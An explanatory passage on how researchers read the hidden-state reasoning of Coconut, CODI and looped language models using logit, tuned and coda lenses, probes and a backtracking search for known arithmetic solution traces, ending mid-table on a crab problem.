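# Which of several valid solutions a language model follows when it reasons in hidden states

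## Latent reasoning and problems with several valid solutions

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. To solve a hard problem, most current models first write out intermediate steps as readable text. In latent reasoning, these steps instead stay inside the model as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that one round of computation produces and the next uses as input.

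When a model reasons in hidden states, a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, because many problems have several correct solutions. For example, to find how many eggs remain after breakfast and baking, you can subtract the two amounts one after the other, or add them and subtract the total. A model might have used either method, both, or neither. Since late 2024, several research groups have trained small models to reason in hidden states and tried to work out from those states what the models computed.

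### Tokens, hidden states and written reasoning

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each input token with a vector, the token's embedding, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Much of this research still uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), whose hidden states have 768 entries. Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model about ten times the size, has hidden states of 2,048 entries.

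The entries have no plain meaning one by one, as Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field. To get back to words the model uses its output matrix W, also called the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the last layer's hidden state h by W gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

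P(next token) = softmax(W h)

The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs again with that token's embedding as an additional input. It does not feed the rest of the information in its last hidden state back into the first layer.

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes this limit as the model's depth and compares written reasoning to the working a person jots down during a hard sum. The model writes the result of a first step, which then becomes input for another pass through the layers. The reasoning steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought.

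Latent reasoning keeps this loop but doesn't produce words at each step. The last hidden state becomes the next input, in place of a token's embedding. A vector fed back this way is called a latent token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general rule as eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ), where hₜ is the hidden state at position t, eₜ₊₁ is the next input, and g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a set number of latent tokens, six in the main studies, the model returns to producing words and gives its answer.

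### How Coconut and CODI learn to reason in vectors

The best-known design is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They argued that most words in a written chain of thought make the text fluent but contribute little to the reasoning. Coconut uses special markers to open and close the latent stretch. Between them, the model takes its last hidden state directly as its next input, so g does nothing. A researcher can still compute W h at these positions to see which words score highest, but the model does not use it.

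Training starts with written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with latent tokens. In one arithmetic problem that Hao and colleagues print, John's grass grows half an inch a month. He cuts it back to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4, at $100 a cut, and the model must work out what he pays per year. The recorded solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The model first learns to write all four. Two latent tokens then replace the first step, and the model writes the other three. In the next stage, four latent tokens replace the first two steps, and in the stage after that, six replace the first three, leaving only 100 × 3 = 300 and the answer as text. The last stage removes any remaining written steps, so the model goes directly from six latent tokens to 300.

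The training loss (the error measure that training reduces) covers only the text after the latent tokens, so it never compares a latent token with the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues stress that the procedure favours vectors that help predict the rest of the solution, which a vector could do without restating the deleted step. In the grass problem, the first pair of latent tokens need not encode the number 2. By the end of training, six latent tokens replace four arithmetic steps, and nothing specifies which tokens should represent which step.

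A trained Coconut model receives the question followed by an opening marker, produces a fixed number of latent tokens, and, after a closing marker, writes the answer as ordinary text. Hao and colleagues also tried letting a small classifier decide when to end the latent reasoning, found that it worked about equally well, and kept the fixed number.

CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) presented in *CODI*, has no stages. It relies on self-distillation: one network plays both teacher and student, and training pulls the student's hidden states toward the teacher's. In the teacher task the model receives a question and learns to write the recorded solution and the answer. In the student task it receives the same question, produces six latent tokens, and learns to give the answer without any written steps. The two tasks meet at a single position, the colon in the phrase "The answer is:",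 directly before the answer. There a third term in the loss measures how far apart the two hidden states are, layer by layer:

L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(match)

L(match) = (1/M) Σₗ |hₗ(teacher) − hₗ(student)|

Here M is the number of layers, l runs over them, and α, β and γ are fixed weights. The matching term treats the teacher's hidden states as fixed targets, so it adjusts only the student's. When the teacher reaches the colon, it has already processed a full written solution, which affects its hidden state there. A student that reproduces this hidden state must have obtained equivalent information from its latent tokens or directly from the question. The loss does not favour one source over the other. CODI also puts a small trained network between each latent token and the next, and this network is the g in the general rule.

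Shen and colleagues also removed the last written step from the training solutions. For the grass problem, the teacher would be given 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 and 12 ÷ 4 = 3, and would then have to produce 300 without a written 100 × 3 = 300 to copy it from. Copying would have let the teacher skip the reasoning that its hidden state was supposed to contain. Restoring the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on a standard test of school arithmetic from 43.7 to 31.7 percent. Without the matching term, it fell to 24.5 percent. Because training leaves out the last written step, one would expect a CODI model to do its final calculation at the answer, with only the earlier results among the latent tokens.

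Both methods depend on training with human-readable written solutions. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained GPT-2 on latent tokens and answers alone, it scored 14.4 percent on the same test, slightly below the 16.5 percent of a GPT-2 that answers immediately. GPT-2 scored 34.1 percent with the full Coconut procedure and 42.9 percent when it wrote out the steps. If a familiar solution later appears in the vectors, this training is a likely reason. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, caution that a model that learned latent reasoning with less exposure to written language, for instance during pretraining, might be much harder to interpret.

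### Looped models, and latent reasoning in late 2026

Coconut and CODI lengthen the sequence by adding latent tokens, each at its own position, that later positions can use. Other models run the same layers several times at one position, refining the hidden state without adding positions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call these looped models depth-based, and call Coconut and CODI width-based. The difference matters a great deal for interpreting hidden states. In Coconut or CODI, one can try to match the latent tokens between the question and the answer to the steps of a solution, whereas a looped model produces successive versions of the same hidden state.

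Looping, previously a research topic, made the news in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, and that the model would reveal less of its "thinking" as a result. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), called the technique "recurrent depth", which is another name for looping. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Hashim, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The worry is about oversight, because people check what a model is doing partly by reading its chain of thought. Chivers writes in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) that the leading models had until then written their reasoning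 in English.

None of these reports describes Coconut-style latent tokens in a deployed model, and findings about Coconut can't be assumed to hold for a looped model without new experiments. The experiments on latent tokens use far smaller models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces Coconut and CODI on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes 8 billion parameters as large-scale.

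Coconut has not clearly benefited from larger models. Its advantage over answering immediately was more than 17 percentage points with GPT-2. Hao and colleagues later measured an advantage of 5.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter one, although those runs used one latent token per step instead of two and a much shorter training schedule. They suspect that the larger models' long training on ordinary text makes it harder for them to switch to latent reasoning. Newer methods do better. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) build each latent token as a weighted mixture of word embeddings. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a cap of about 4,000 reasoning tokens, their method scored 79.8 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 73.8 percent for written reasoning.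 It used about 760 latent tokens per problem, while written reasoning used about 2,770 tokens. It is harder to compare 760 latent tokens with a four-step solution than to compare six, which is one reason why most attempts to identify solutions have used small models.

### The three datasets

Most of this work uses the same three collections of problems.

| Dataset | Task | Steps in the recorded solution | Training problems | Test problems |
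|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | School arithmetic in words | 1 to 8 | 385,620 | 1,319 |
| PrOntoQA | True or false: does a thing have a property? | 6 | 9,000 | 800 |
| ProsQA | Which of two categories does a thing belong to? | 3 to 6 | 17,886 | 500 |

GSM8k-Aug is an enlarged version of GSM8k, the standard arithmetic test. Its makers used GPT-4 to generate the extra training problems and reduced the solutions to equations without words. In a typical problem, 30 percent of 600 employees got a promotion and 10 percent got a bonus, and the task is to find how many got neither. The recorded steps are 600 × 30/100 = 180, 600 × 10/100 = 60, 180 + 60 = 240 and 600 − 240 = 360.

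The other two datasets test logic with invented words. A PrOntoQA problem contains a couple of dozen statements such as "Each vumpus is a brimpus", along with the fact that Max is a vumpus, and the model must decide whether it is true that Max is not wooden. The solution is to follow the statements from category to category until one gives the answer. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues created for the Coconut experiments, contains questions of the form "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Its statements form a graph with an average of 23 categories or names and 36 links. A path leads from Tom to the right category and none leads to the wrong one, but many links lead to dead ends. Coconut reached 97.0 percent on ProsQA with GPT-2, against 77.5 percent for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues took this as a sign that latent tokens can follow several branches at once.

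Logic problems can also have more than one solution. The ProsQA graphs contain 1.6 shortest paths on average, as well as longer valid paths. In the problem about Tom, the recorded solution goes from terpus to brimpus to lempus. The statements also permit an equally valid path that is one step longer, from terpus to gerpus to brimpus to lempus.

### When two solutions differ

A solution trace is the ordered list of steps in one way of solving a problem, each with its operands (the numbers it starts from) and its result. A gold trace is one that a dataset records as correct. Drawing traces as graphs helps to compare them, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe do this before they search a model for the traces. Each number is a node, and an arrow runs from each operand to the result of its step. A result used as an operand in a later step keeps the same node, so the arrows connect the steps and end at the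 answer.

The graph shows which results depend on which others, but not the order of independent steps. In the employee problem, the graph is the same whether one calculates the 180 promotions or the 60 bonuses first. Subtracting 180 from 600 to get 420, and then subtracting 60, is a different trace because it contains 420 instead of 240. Two traces differ when one contains a result that the other lacks, or when they get the same result from different operands or by a different operation.

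The first of these differences is easier to look for in a model. A distinguishing value is an intermediate result that one valid solution produces and another does not. If R(A) and R(B) are the sets of intermediate results in traces A and B, the distinguishing values are the numbers in exactly one of the two sets.

In one problem from the GSM8k test set, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. At least four two-step traces lead to the correct answer, which is that she makes $18 a day.

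| First step | Second step | Intermediate result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 9 |
| 3 + 4 = 7 | (16 − 7) × 2 = 18 | 7 |
| 16 − 3 = 13 | (13 − 4) × 2 = 18 | 13 |
| 2 × 16 = 32 | 32 − 2 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 18 | 32 |

The intermediate result is the number of eggs for sale (9) in the first trace, the number Janet uses (7) in the second, and the number left after breakfast (13) in the third. In the fourth, it is the price of all 16 eggs (32), from which the value of the ones she keeps is then deducted. In principle, these numbers distinguish the four traces. None of them appears in the question, so a 32 in the vectors could not simply be copied from the prompt.

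They do not distinguish every pair of solutions. For example, the number of eggs Janet has left to sell can be calculated as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 or as 16 − (3 + 4) = 9. The second calculation adds the two uses before subtracting, but the operands, the result and all later steps are the same, so a 9 in the vectors fits both. Changing the numbers in the question would not help, because the two expressions are always equal.

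Some of the differences between the traces come from how they are divided into steps, because several steps in the table contain more than one operation. Worked from left to right, 16 − 3 − 4 gives 13 and then 9. The third trace also reaches 13, and its second step has to compute 13 − 4 = 9 before doubling. If every operation is written on its own line, the first and third traces become the same calculation, with results 13, 9 and 18. Similarly, 16 − (3 + 4) and the second trace both give 7, 9 and 18. Only the trace through 32 never computes 9, and it computes 6, 8 and perhaps 26 instead.

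A 9 in the vectors is therefore evidence against the fourth trace, but little evidence for or against the other three. A 13 next to a 9 does not show that the model holds two solutions, because a single calculation produces both. It is unknown whether a small network goes through these sub-steps one at a time or takes in several numbers at once, and the way a dataset punctuates its equations does not show which it does.

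### A collection of alternative solutions

GSM8k-Aug records one solution per problem. To study whether latent tokens hold several solutions at once, Deng and colleagues built MultiChain GSM8k-Aug from the 1,319 test problems. They gave GPT-5 each problem with its recorded solution and answer, and asked for other valid ways to reach the answer, written as bare equations with the same number of steps as the original. They checked the proposals by hand and removed those with faulty logic or the wrong format. They then compared the remaining solutions by edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another) and kept only those whose similarity to each other was below 0.9. Of the 1,319 problems, 1,310 had more than one solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe combined this set with the original solutions for their own search, which gave them between one and ten gold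 traces per problem, with a median of five.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the ducks problem, which also shows that string similarity is a poor measure of similarity between calculations. The filter rejected 16 − (3 + 4) = 9 as too close to the recorded solution. This loses little, because the two can't be told apart by their values. But the filter also rejected 16 − 4 = 12 followed by (12 − 3) × 2 = 18, a near copy of the trace through 13, even though the value 12 distinguishes the two traces. A model that subtracted the muffin eggs first would produce 12, and a search limited to the filtered set would have no trace to match it with.

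Because MultiChain fixes the number of steps, it also leaves out valid solutions that are longer or shorter than the original. The original ducks solution has two steps, so the three-step version, 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18, cannot appear. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a case where this mattered, in a problem about three people who own 40, 36 and 46 crabs. The recorded solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 before adding the 46. A Coconut model answered correctly with 36 and 46 visible in its latent tokens but no sign of 76, as if it had added all three numbers at once. That solution is valid, but it takes three steps instead of four, so MultiChain does not contain it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that listing every valid solution to a problem is impractical and often impossible. When a search finds none of the known traces, the model may still have followed an unlisted one.

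### What a model might be doing

If a model answers the ducks problem correctly after six latent tokens, the simplest possibility is that it carried out one solution. Its vectors would then hold the values of a single trace, such as 7 and 9, with each result appearing before it is used.

The model might also hold several solutions at once. Researchers call this superposition, a term from physics, and mean that one vector carries several candidate steps or whole solutions. In the duck problem, finding 32 and 9 in the same run would be much better evidence of superposition than finding 13 and 9, because no single trace in the table needs both 32 and 9. Even then, the model might use only one of the solutions for its answer.

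The latent tokens might instead hold only part of a solution. This is plausible for a CODI model, because its training leaves the last step to the answer position. In the ducks problem, the latent tokens would then include a 9, and the model would double it at the end. The missing part could also be an earlier step, which the layers may have computed while processing the question, before the first latent token.

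The remaining possibility is that the model takes a shortcut, reaching the answer without the steps the task was meant to require. PrOntoQA accidentally allows one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can solve every problem in the set by moving, at each fork, to the category with the most onward links, which is usually the one the prompt mentions most often. A model could therefore answer correctly by counting mentions, without doing any logic or using its latent tokens. Arithmetic offers fewer shortcuts, but GPT-2 solves roughly one in six GSM8k problems with no written or latent reasoning steps. For those problems at least, a correct answer after six latent tokens doesn't prove that the model used them.

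## Reading a hidden state as words and numbers

A number such as 9 or 32 can't be read directly from the entries of a latent token, so researchers usually use vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. They treat the token's vector as if the model were about to produce a word from it, and look at which words score highest.

### From a vector to a ranked list

To read Coconut and CODI this way, Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the hidden state h after the last layer, apply the model's final normalisation, multiply the result by the output matrix W, and keep the ten tokens with the highest scores. In full, the probabilities are:

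p = softmax(W · LN(h))

LN stands for layer normalisation, which the simpler formula for next-token probabilities left out. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling.

Suppose a toy model has four entries per hidden state and a vocabulary of four tokens. If h = (6, 2, 6, 2), the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalisation without the learned rescaling gives (1, −1, 1, −1). Each token's score is the dot product of this vector with the token's row of W.

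| Token | Row of W | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 64% |
| 13 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 24% |
| 7 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 9% |
| eggs | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 3% |

The two highest-ranked tokens are 9 and 13. Softmax always divides 100 percent of the probability among the tokens, so any vector produces a ranked list, even a vector that has nothing to do with words. A high rank means little until we know how often the same token ranks high for unrelated problems.

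The method is older than latent reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Nostalgebraist decoded GPT-2's hidden states layer by layer and found that the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction.

Vocabulary projection suits a last-layer latent token because W was trained to decode vectors from that layer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the projection gives the same ranking the model would use to choose a word if it were generating text. But neither Coconut's training nor CODI's requires the ranking at a latent position to make sense. In CODI, the projection also shows the vector before the small extra network transforms it into the next input.

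In practice the readings are often easy to follow. In one GSM8k problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The recorded solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut model built on GPT-2 answered correctly, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe print what its vectors projected to:

| Reading | Top-ranked token | Relevant numbers ranked second or third |
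|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that precedes an answer | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 | |
| 3 | end-of-text marker | |
| 4 | marker that precedes an answer | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 | |
| 6 | marker that precedes an answer | 30 |
| 7 | 70 | |

Six latent tokens give seven readings because the last reading comes from a vector that the model does not feed back. The operands appear just before each result, and the results follow the order of the recorded solution.

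CODI's readings are sparser. In a problem about the cost of yogurt, the recorded results are 60, 15 and 75. The GPT-2 version of CODI had 60 at the top of its first reading and 15 at the top of its third. The 75 appeared only at the answer position, as expected, since CODI's training leaves out the last written step. Unrelated words such as "video" and "Sport" appeared lower in the lists.

### What the projection misses

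Vocabulary projection can show only single tokens. A tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) may split a decimal or a large number into several tokens, so at most one of them shows up. Dilgren and Wiegreffe use the first non-zero whole number among these tokens to represent the full number. They therefore count a "5" as a match for 0.5, although a vector that holds 5 would also show up as "5".

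Percentages cause a similar problem. The recorded solution to a problem about watermelons has 30/100 for 30 percent, but the Coconut model's vectors showed a 30 and no 100. In a problem about recycling, the recorded solution adds 6 + 15 = 21 and then multiplies by 4. The model gave the right answer, 84, but its readings included 210 and 2100, not 21. Dilgren and Wiegreffe can't tell whether the model combined the two steps or the projection garbled the 21.

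The operators +, −, × and ÷ rarely appear, so a researcher has to infer the operation from the numbers. A 9 followed by an 18 fits both 9 × 2 and 9 + 9, so solutions that differ only in their operations look identical.

A vector can also hold information along directions that match no token's row in W, and later layers might use it even though no word for it ranks highly. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, makes the same point and adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at an earlier one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the method is also correlational, so finding a number in a vector does not show that the number affected the answer.

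A list of the ten most likely tokens leaves out more for some models than for others. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured how many tokens it takes to cover 90 percent of the probability for the median GSM8k-Aug problem. Ten were enough for both Coconut models and for CODI on GPT-2, but CODI on Llama-3.2-1B needed about 5,000. They used the top ten for all four models to keep the comparison consistent. For the Llama version of CODI, a number's absence from the top ten is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks it, which matters for any search for complete solutions in the readings.

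### Earlier layers and the tuned lens

Projection can also be applied below the last layer, to see when a value first appears, but this needs a stronger assumption. Each layer adds an update F to the hidden state it receives:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

The last hidden state is therefore hₗ plus the updates from all the remaining layers. Belrose and colleagues show that the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero. It works only if the intermediate vector is already in the format that the output matrix decodes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists this assumption as the technique's main limitation.

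The assumption often fails. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two models released after GPT-2, the lens's top-ranked token was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, and its average distribution differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

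Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before projecting:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ translate the layer's format into the last layer's. Training adjusts them to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, without changing the model. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

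A last-layer latent token needs no translation, so the tuned lens can help only with earlier layers. So far there is little evidence that it improves readings of CODI. An informal test on the Llama version used a problem in which a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The plain lens showed the intermediate results 8 and 16. A tuned lens trained on ordinary text also showed a 10, which the tester took to be the final answer. The correct answer is 24, so it is unclear what the 10 represents. Corrections trained on the latent tokens mostly reproduced the last layer's readings, which is what the training rewards.

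### The coda lens and looped models

In a looped model, it is less obvious where to read. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, studied Huginn-3.5B, which has two opening layers, four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers called the coda. With 16 repetitions, this makes 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers in all. They used the logit lens and also a "coda lens", which sends a hidden state s through the coda C before projecting it:

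p = softmax(W · N(C(N(s))))

N is Huginn's own form of normalisation. The coda prepares the loop's output for the output matrix, so one might expect it to give the better reading throughout.

Whether a lens gave words or numbers depended on the layer. On one arithmetic question, the logit lens turned the output of the fourth repeated layer into "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens turned the same vector into 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. At the first repeated layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The pattern held across 100 questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to work as input to both the next repetition and the coda.

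Lu and colleagues then checked whether intermediate results appeared before final answers, using the lens that worked best at each of two layers. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that calculates step by step should show the 6 before the 7. They used 67 such questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose results were single digits. Both numbers rose quickly in the lens rankings during the first few repetitions, with the final answer ahead of the intermediate result. Around the sixth repetition, the two swapped places in most examples, and the researchers did not explain why.

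They conclude that there is little evidence of a latent chain of thought, but don't rule one out. There may have been little latent reasoning in Huginn to find. Without written steps, it solved 3.1 percent of GSM8k problems with 4 repetitions and 4.9 percent with 32, and further repetitions did not help. With written steps, it solved 24.9 percent under strict marking and 38.1 percent under lenient marking.

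*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the negative result. Wang and Reid calculated how a small change in one hidden state changes a later one, averaged this over 1,000 text passages, and used the average as a "lens" to translate between the two states. They found that Huginn carries content through all 16 repetitions, but that a given lens can read it only within about two repetitions of the lens's target layer.

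In Ouro-2.6B, which runs its whole stack of layers four times, a lens aimed at the final layer showed only punctuation during the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. A state can therefore look unreadable because of the lens used. This makes the failure to see ordered steps in Huginn weaker evidence against them, though it doesn't show that Huginn calculates that way.

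### A task with a known path

With school arithmetic, a missing number could mean that the lens failed or that the model took another route. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, reduced this ambiguity by training small CODI models on a task whose intermediate values are known. Each problem is a list of whole numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, from 1 to 49. The running value s starts at x₁ and changes at each step:

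sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe each of these problems as having one valid trace, although one could also multiply out the formula and calculate x₁x₂x₃ + x₃ + 1, which gives 21 without passing through 5. But the written solutions used in training always list the running values, and a 5 in the vectors would point to the step-by-step route.

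The standard model had three layers, 256 entries per vector and six latent tokens. What Liang and Pan could read depended on the number of steps, n:

| Steps | Intermediate values | Values readable in the latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | s₂ | s₂, at all six latent tokens |
| 3 | s₂, s₃ | s₂ early and s₃ near the closing marker; in some runs only s₃ |
| 4 or more | s₂ to sₙ | only sₙ, or sₙ₋₁ followed by sₙ |

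In the two-step task, the logit lens gave s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the latent token. Guessing among 50 values would give 0.02. These averages cover all three layers and all test problems, so they don't show the probability at any particular layer.

Liang and Pan checked the result with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies a hidden state by a learned matrix to predict a chosen value. Their matrices had 50 rows, one for each possible value, and they trained a separate probe for every position, depth and target. A probe learns its own directions, so it can find a value that the output matrix would miss. But it can only find values the researcher trains it to predict, and it may pick up information that the model never uses. The probes recovered s₂ almost perfectly at all six latent tokens.

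They could not recover the last input, x₃, from the latent tokens, although they recovered it with about 85 percent accuracy at the answer position. Without x₃, the latent tokens could not have produced the final result. The model computed the last step at the answer position, combining s₂ from the latent tokens with x₃ taken directly from the question.

Because the path was known, Liang and Pan could also test whether a readable value affects the answer. They took two problems with the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and replaced one hidden state in the first problem with its counterpart from the second. Replacing the state at the opening marker switched the answer to that of the second problem in 90 percent of cases. The rate was 72 percent at the second latent token, 0.5 percent at the fifth and zero at the sixth, even though s₂ was readable at all six latent tokens. By the fifth,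 the answer position could already get s₂ from earlier tokens, so the later copies were largely redundant.

Longer problems did not produce longer visible calculations. For example, in a five-step problem, s₄ appeared early in the latent reasoning and s₅ late, but s₂ and s₃ were missing. Liang and Pan also found no complete chain at the positions of the input numbers. Varying the number of latent tokens from 1 to 20 made no reliable difference in the 31-step task, so we can't assume that six latent tokens correspond to six steps.

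They attribute the missing values to the information lost at each step. If x is 10, for example, multiplying by x modulo 50 can give only five results, so ten earlier values lead to each one. About 59 percent of possible inputs share a factor with 50 and merge earlier values in this way. The answer then depends mostly on the last few steps, so a model can often do well without tracking the earlier ones.

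A prime modulus such as 41 removes this possibility, because every multiplication is reversible and each earlier value still matters. With modulus 41, even the last intermediate value was missing from the lens readings, and the model mostly failed. On problems of up to 31 steps, CODI's overall accuracy was 8.7 percent with modulus 41 and 44.0 percent with modulus 50, while a model that wrote out its steps scored 100 percent with both. The values were probably missing from the readings because the model had not worked them out.

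The number of steps at which the chain breaks down varies with the operations. Liang and Pan repeated the experiment with lookup tables instead of arithmetic, using 50 states and eight operations. At five steps, the full chain was readable when every operation merged states, only the late part was readable when some did, and none of it was readable when all the operations were reversible.

When they removed the training term that matches the student's hidden states to the teacher's, the late intermediate values remained readable. When they also stopped training the network to write out solutions, those values were no longer reliably there. At least in this task, the readable values depended on the model having learned to write the same steps as text.

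## Searching the readings for a known solution

A 9 in the readings for the ducks problem is only one number from a solution. To find out how often the readings contain a whole solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that takes a known trace and searches for its numbers, in a workable order, among the ten highest-ranked tokens of each reading. They ran it on 1,194 of the 1,319 GSM8k test problems, excluding those whose recorded solutions were missing or did not end in the correct answer. They skipped the logic problems because the models hardly need their latent tokens there.

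### How the search works

The program starts at the answer and works backwards, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe call it a backtracking search. It has five steps:

1. Draw the trace as a graph of its numbers.
2. Look for the correct final answer among the top ten tokens at the answer position. If the model answered correctly, this check succeeds automatically.
3. Look for the operands of the last step in the readings of the latent tokens.
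4. If one of these operands is the result of an earlier step, look for that step's operands in earlier readings. Continue until no numbers are left to find.
5. Do the same for every other listed solution to the problem.

The program counts the trace as found only if every number in it appears in the readings and every operand appears before its result. It ignores operators because they rarely appear there.

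In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, the recorded trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 70, so the search moves on to 30 and 40. It finds 40 at the top of the fifth reading and 30 at the top of the second. It then finds 5 and 8, the operands of 40, in the fourth reading, and 10 and 3, the operands of 30, in the first, so the whole trace is present. The trace would also count if the 40 came before the 30, because neither depends on the other, but a 10 that appeared only after the 30 would not count.

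A number can appear in several readings. For example, the 30 appears again in the sixth reading. When a trace fits in more than one way, the program keeps the version with the highest ranks and earliest positions.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search under two rules. Under the strict rule, every operand has to appear in the latent readings, even if the question gives it. Under the lenient rule, the program can take operands from the question. For Carmen's puzzles, the lenient search has to find only 30 and 40 in the vectors, because the question gives 10, 3, 5 and 8.

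When a problem has several listed solutions and the program finds more than one, it returns the solution recorded in GSM8k-Aug if that is among them. It returns an alternative only when it doesn't find the GSM8k-Aug solution.

### Three ways to price yogurt

The yogurt problem illustrates both rules. Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, 4 yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends over 30 days. The recorded solution counts 60 yogurts, divides them into 15 groups of four, and multiplies by $5. One could also work out that each yogurt costs $1.25, or multiply 60 by 5 and then divide by 4.

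| Solution | Intermediate results | In the readings of CODI on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15, 15 × 5 = 75 | 60, 15 | 60 first in one reading, 15 first in three |
| 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, 2 × 30 = 60, 60 × 1.25 = 75 | 1.25, 60 | 60 as above, "1" sixth in two readings |
| 2 × 30 = 60, 60 × 5 = 300, 300 ÷ 4 = 75 | 60, 300 | 60 as above, no 300 |

The recorded solution fails under the strict rule because the question's numbers do not appear in CODI's readings. It succeeds under the lenient rule because the program finds 15 in a latent reading and 60 in an earlier one, and takes 2, 30, 4 and 5 from the question.

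The route through $1.25 is harder to judge. Since 1.25 is not a single token, the search would accept a "1" in its place. In the full lists that Dilgren and Wiegreffe print, "1" is in sixth place in the fifth and seventh readings. The lists also contain 60, and the question supplies the other numbers, so their rules would also count this second solution as found. They don't discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from applying their rules to their lists.

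The model probably did not use the $1.25 route. In both readings, the "1" appears below 15 and several of its neighbours, such as 14 and 16, and looks like a by-product of the 15. But the search only checks whether a number is in the top ten, so it would find both solutions and return the recorded one because of its priority rule. If the model had calculated 1.25, the only evidence might have been a "1" somewhere in the lists.

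The third solution is easier to assess because GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for 300, so 300 could have appeared in the readings, but it didn't. Its absence counts somewhat against this solution, although a number can be in a vector without ranking in the top ten.

### A crab solution missing from the list

In the crab problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer and Rani has ten more than Monic. The recorded solution is 40 − 4 = 36, 36 + 40 = 76, 36 + 10 = 46 and 76 + 46 = 122. Coconut on GPT-2 gave the correct total, and these are the relevant numbers in its readings:

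| Reading | Top-ranked token | Relevant numbers further down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that precedes an answer | 4, 40 |
| 2 | 36 | 40 |
| 3 | end-of-text marker | |
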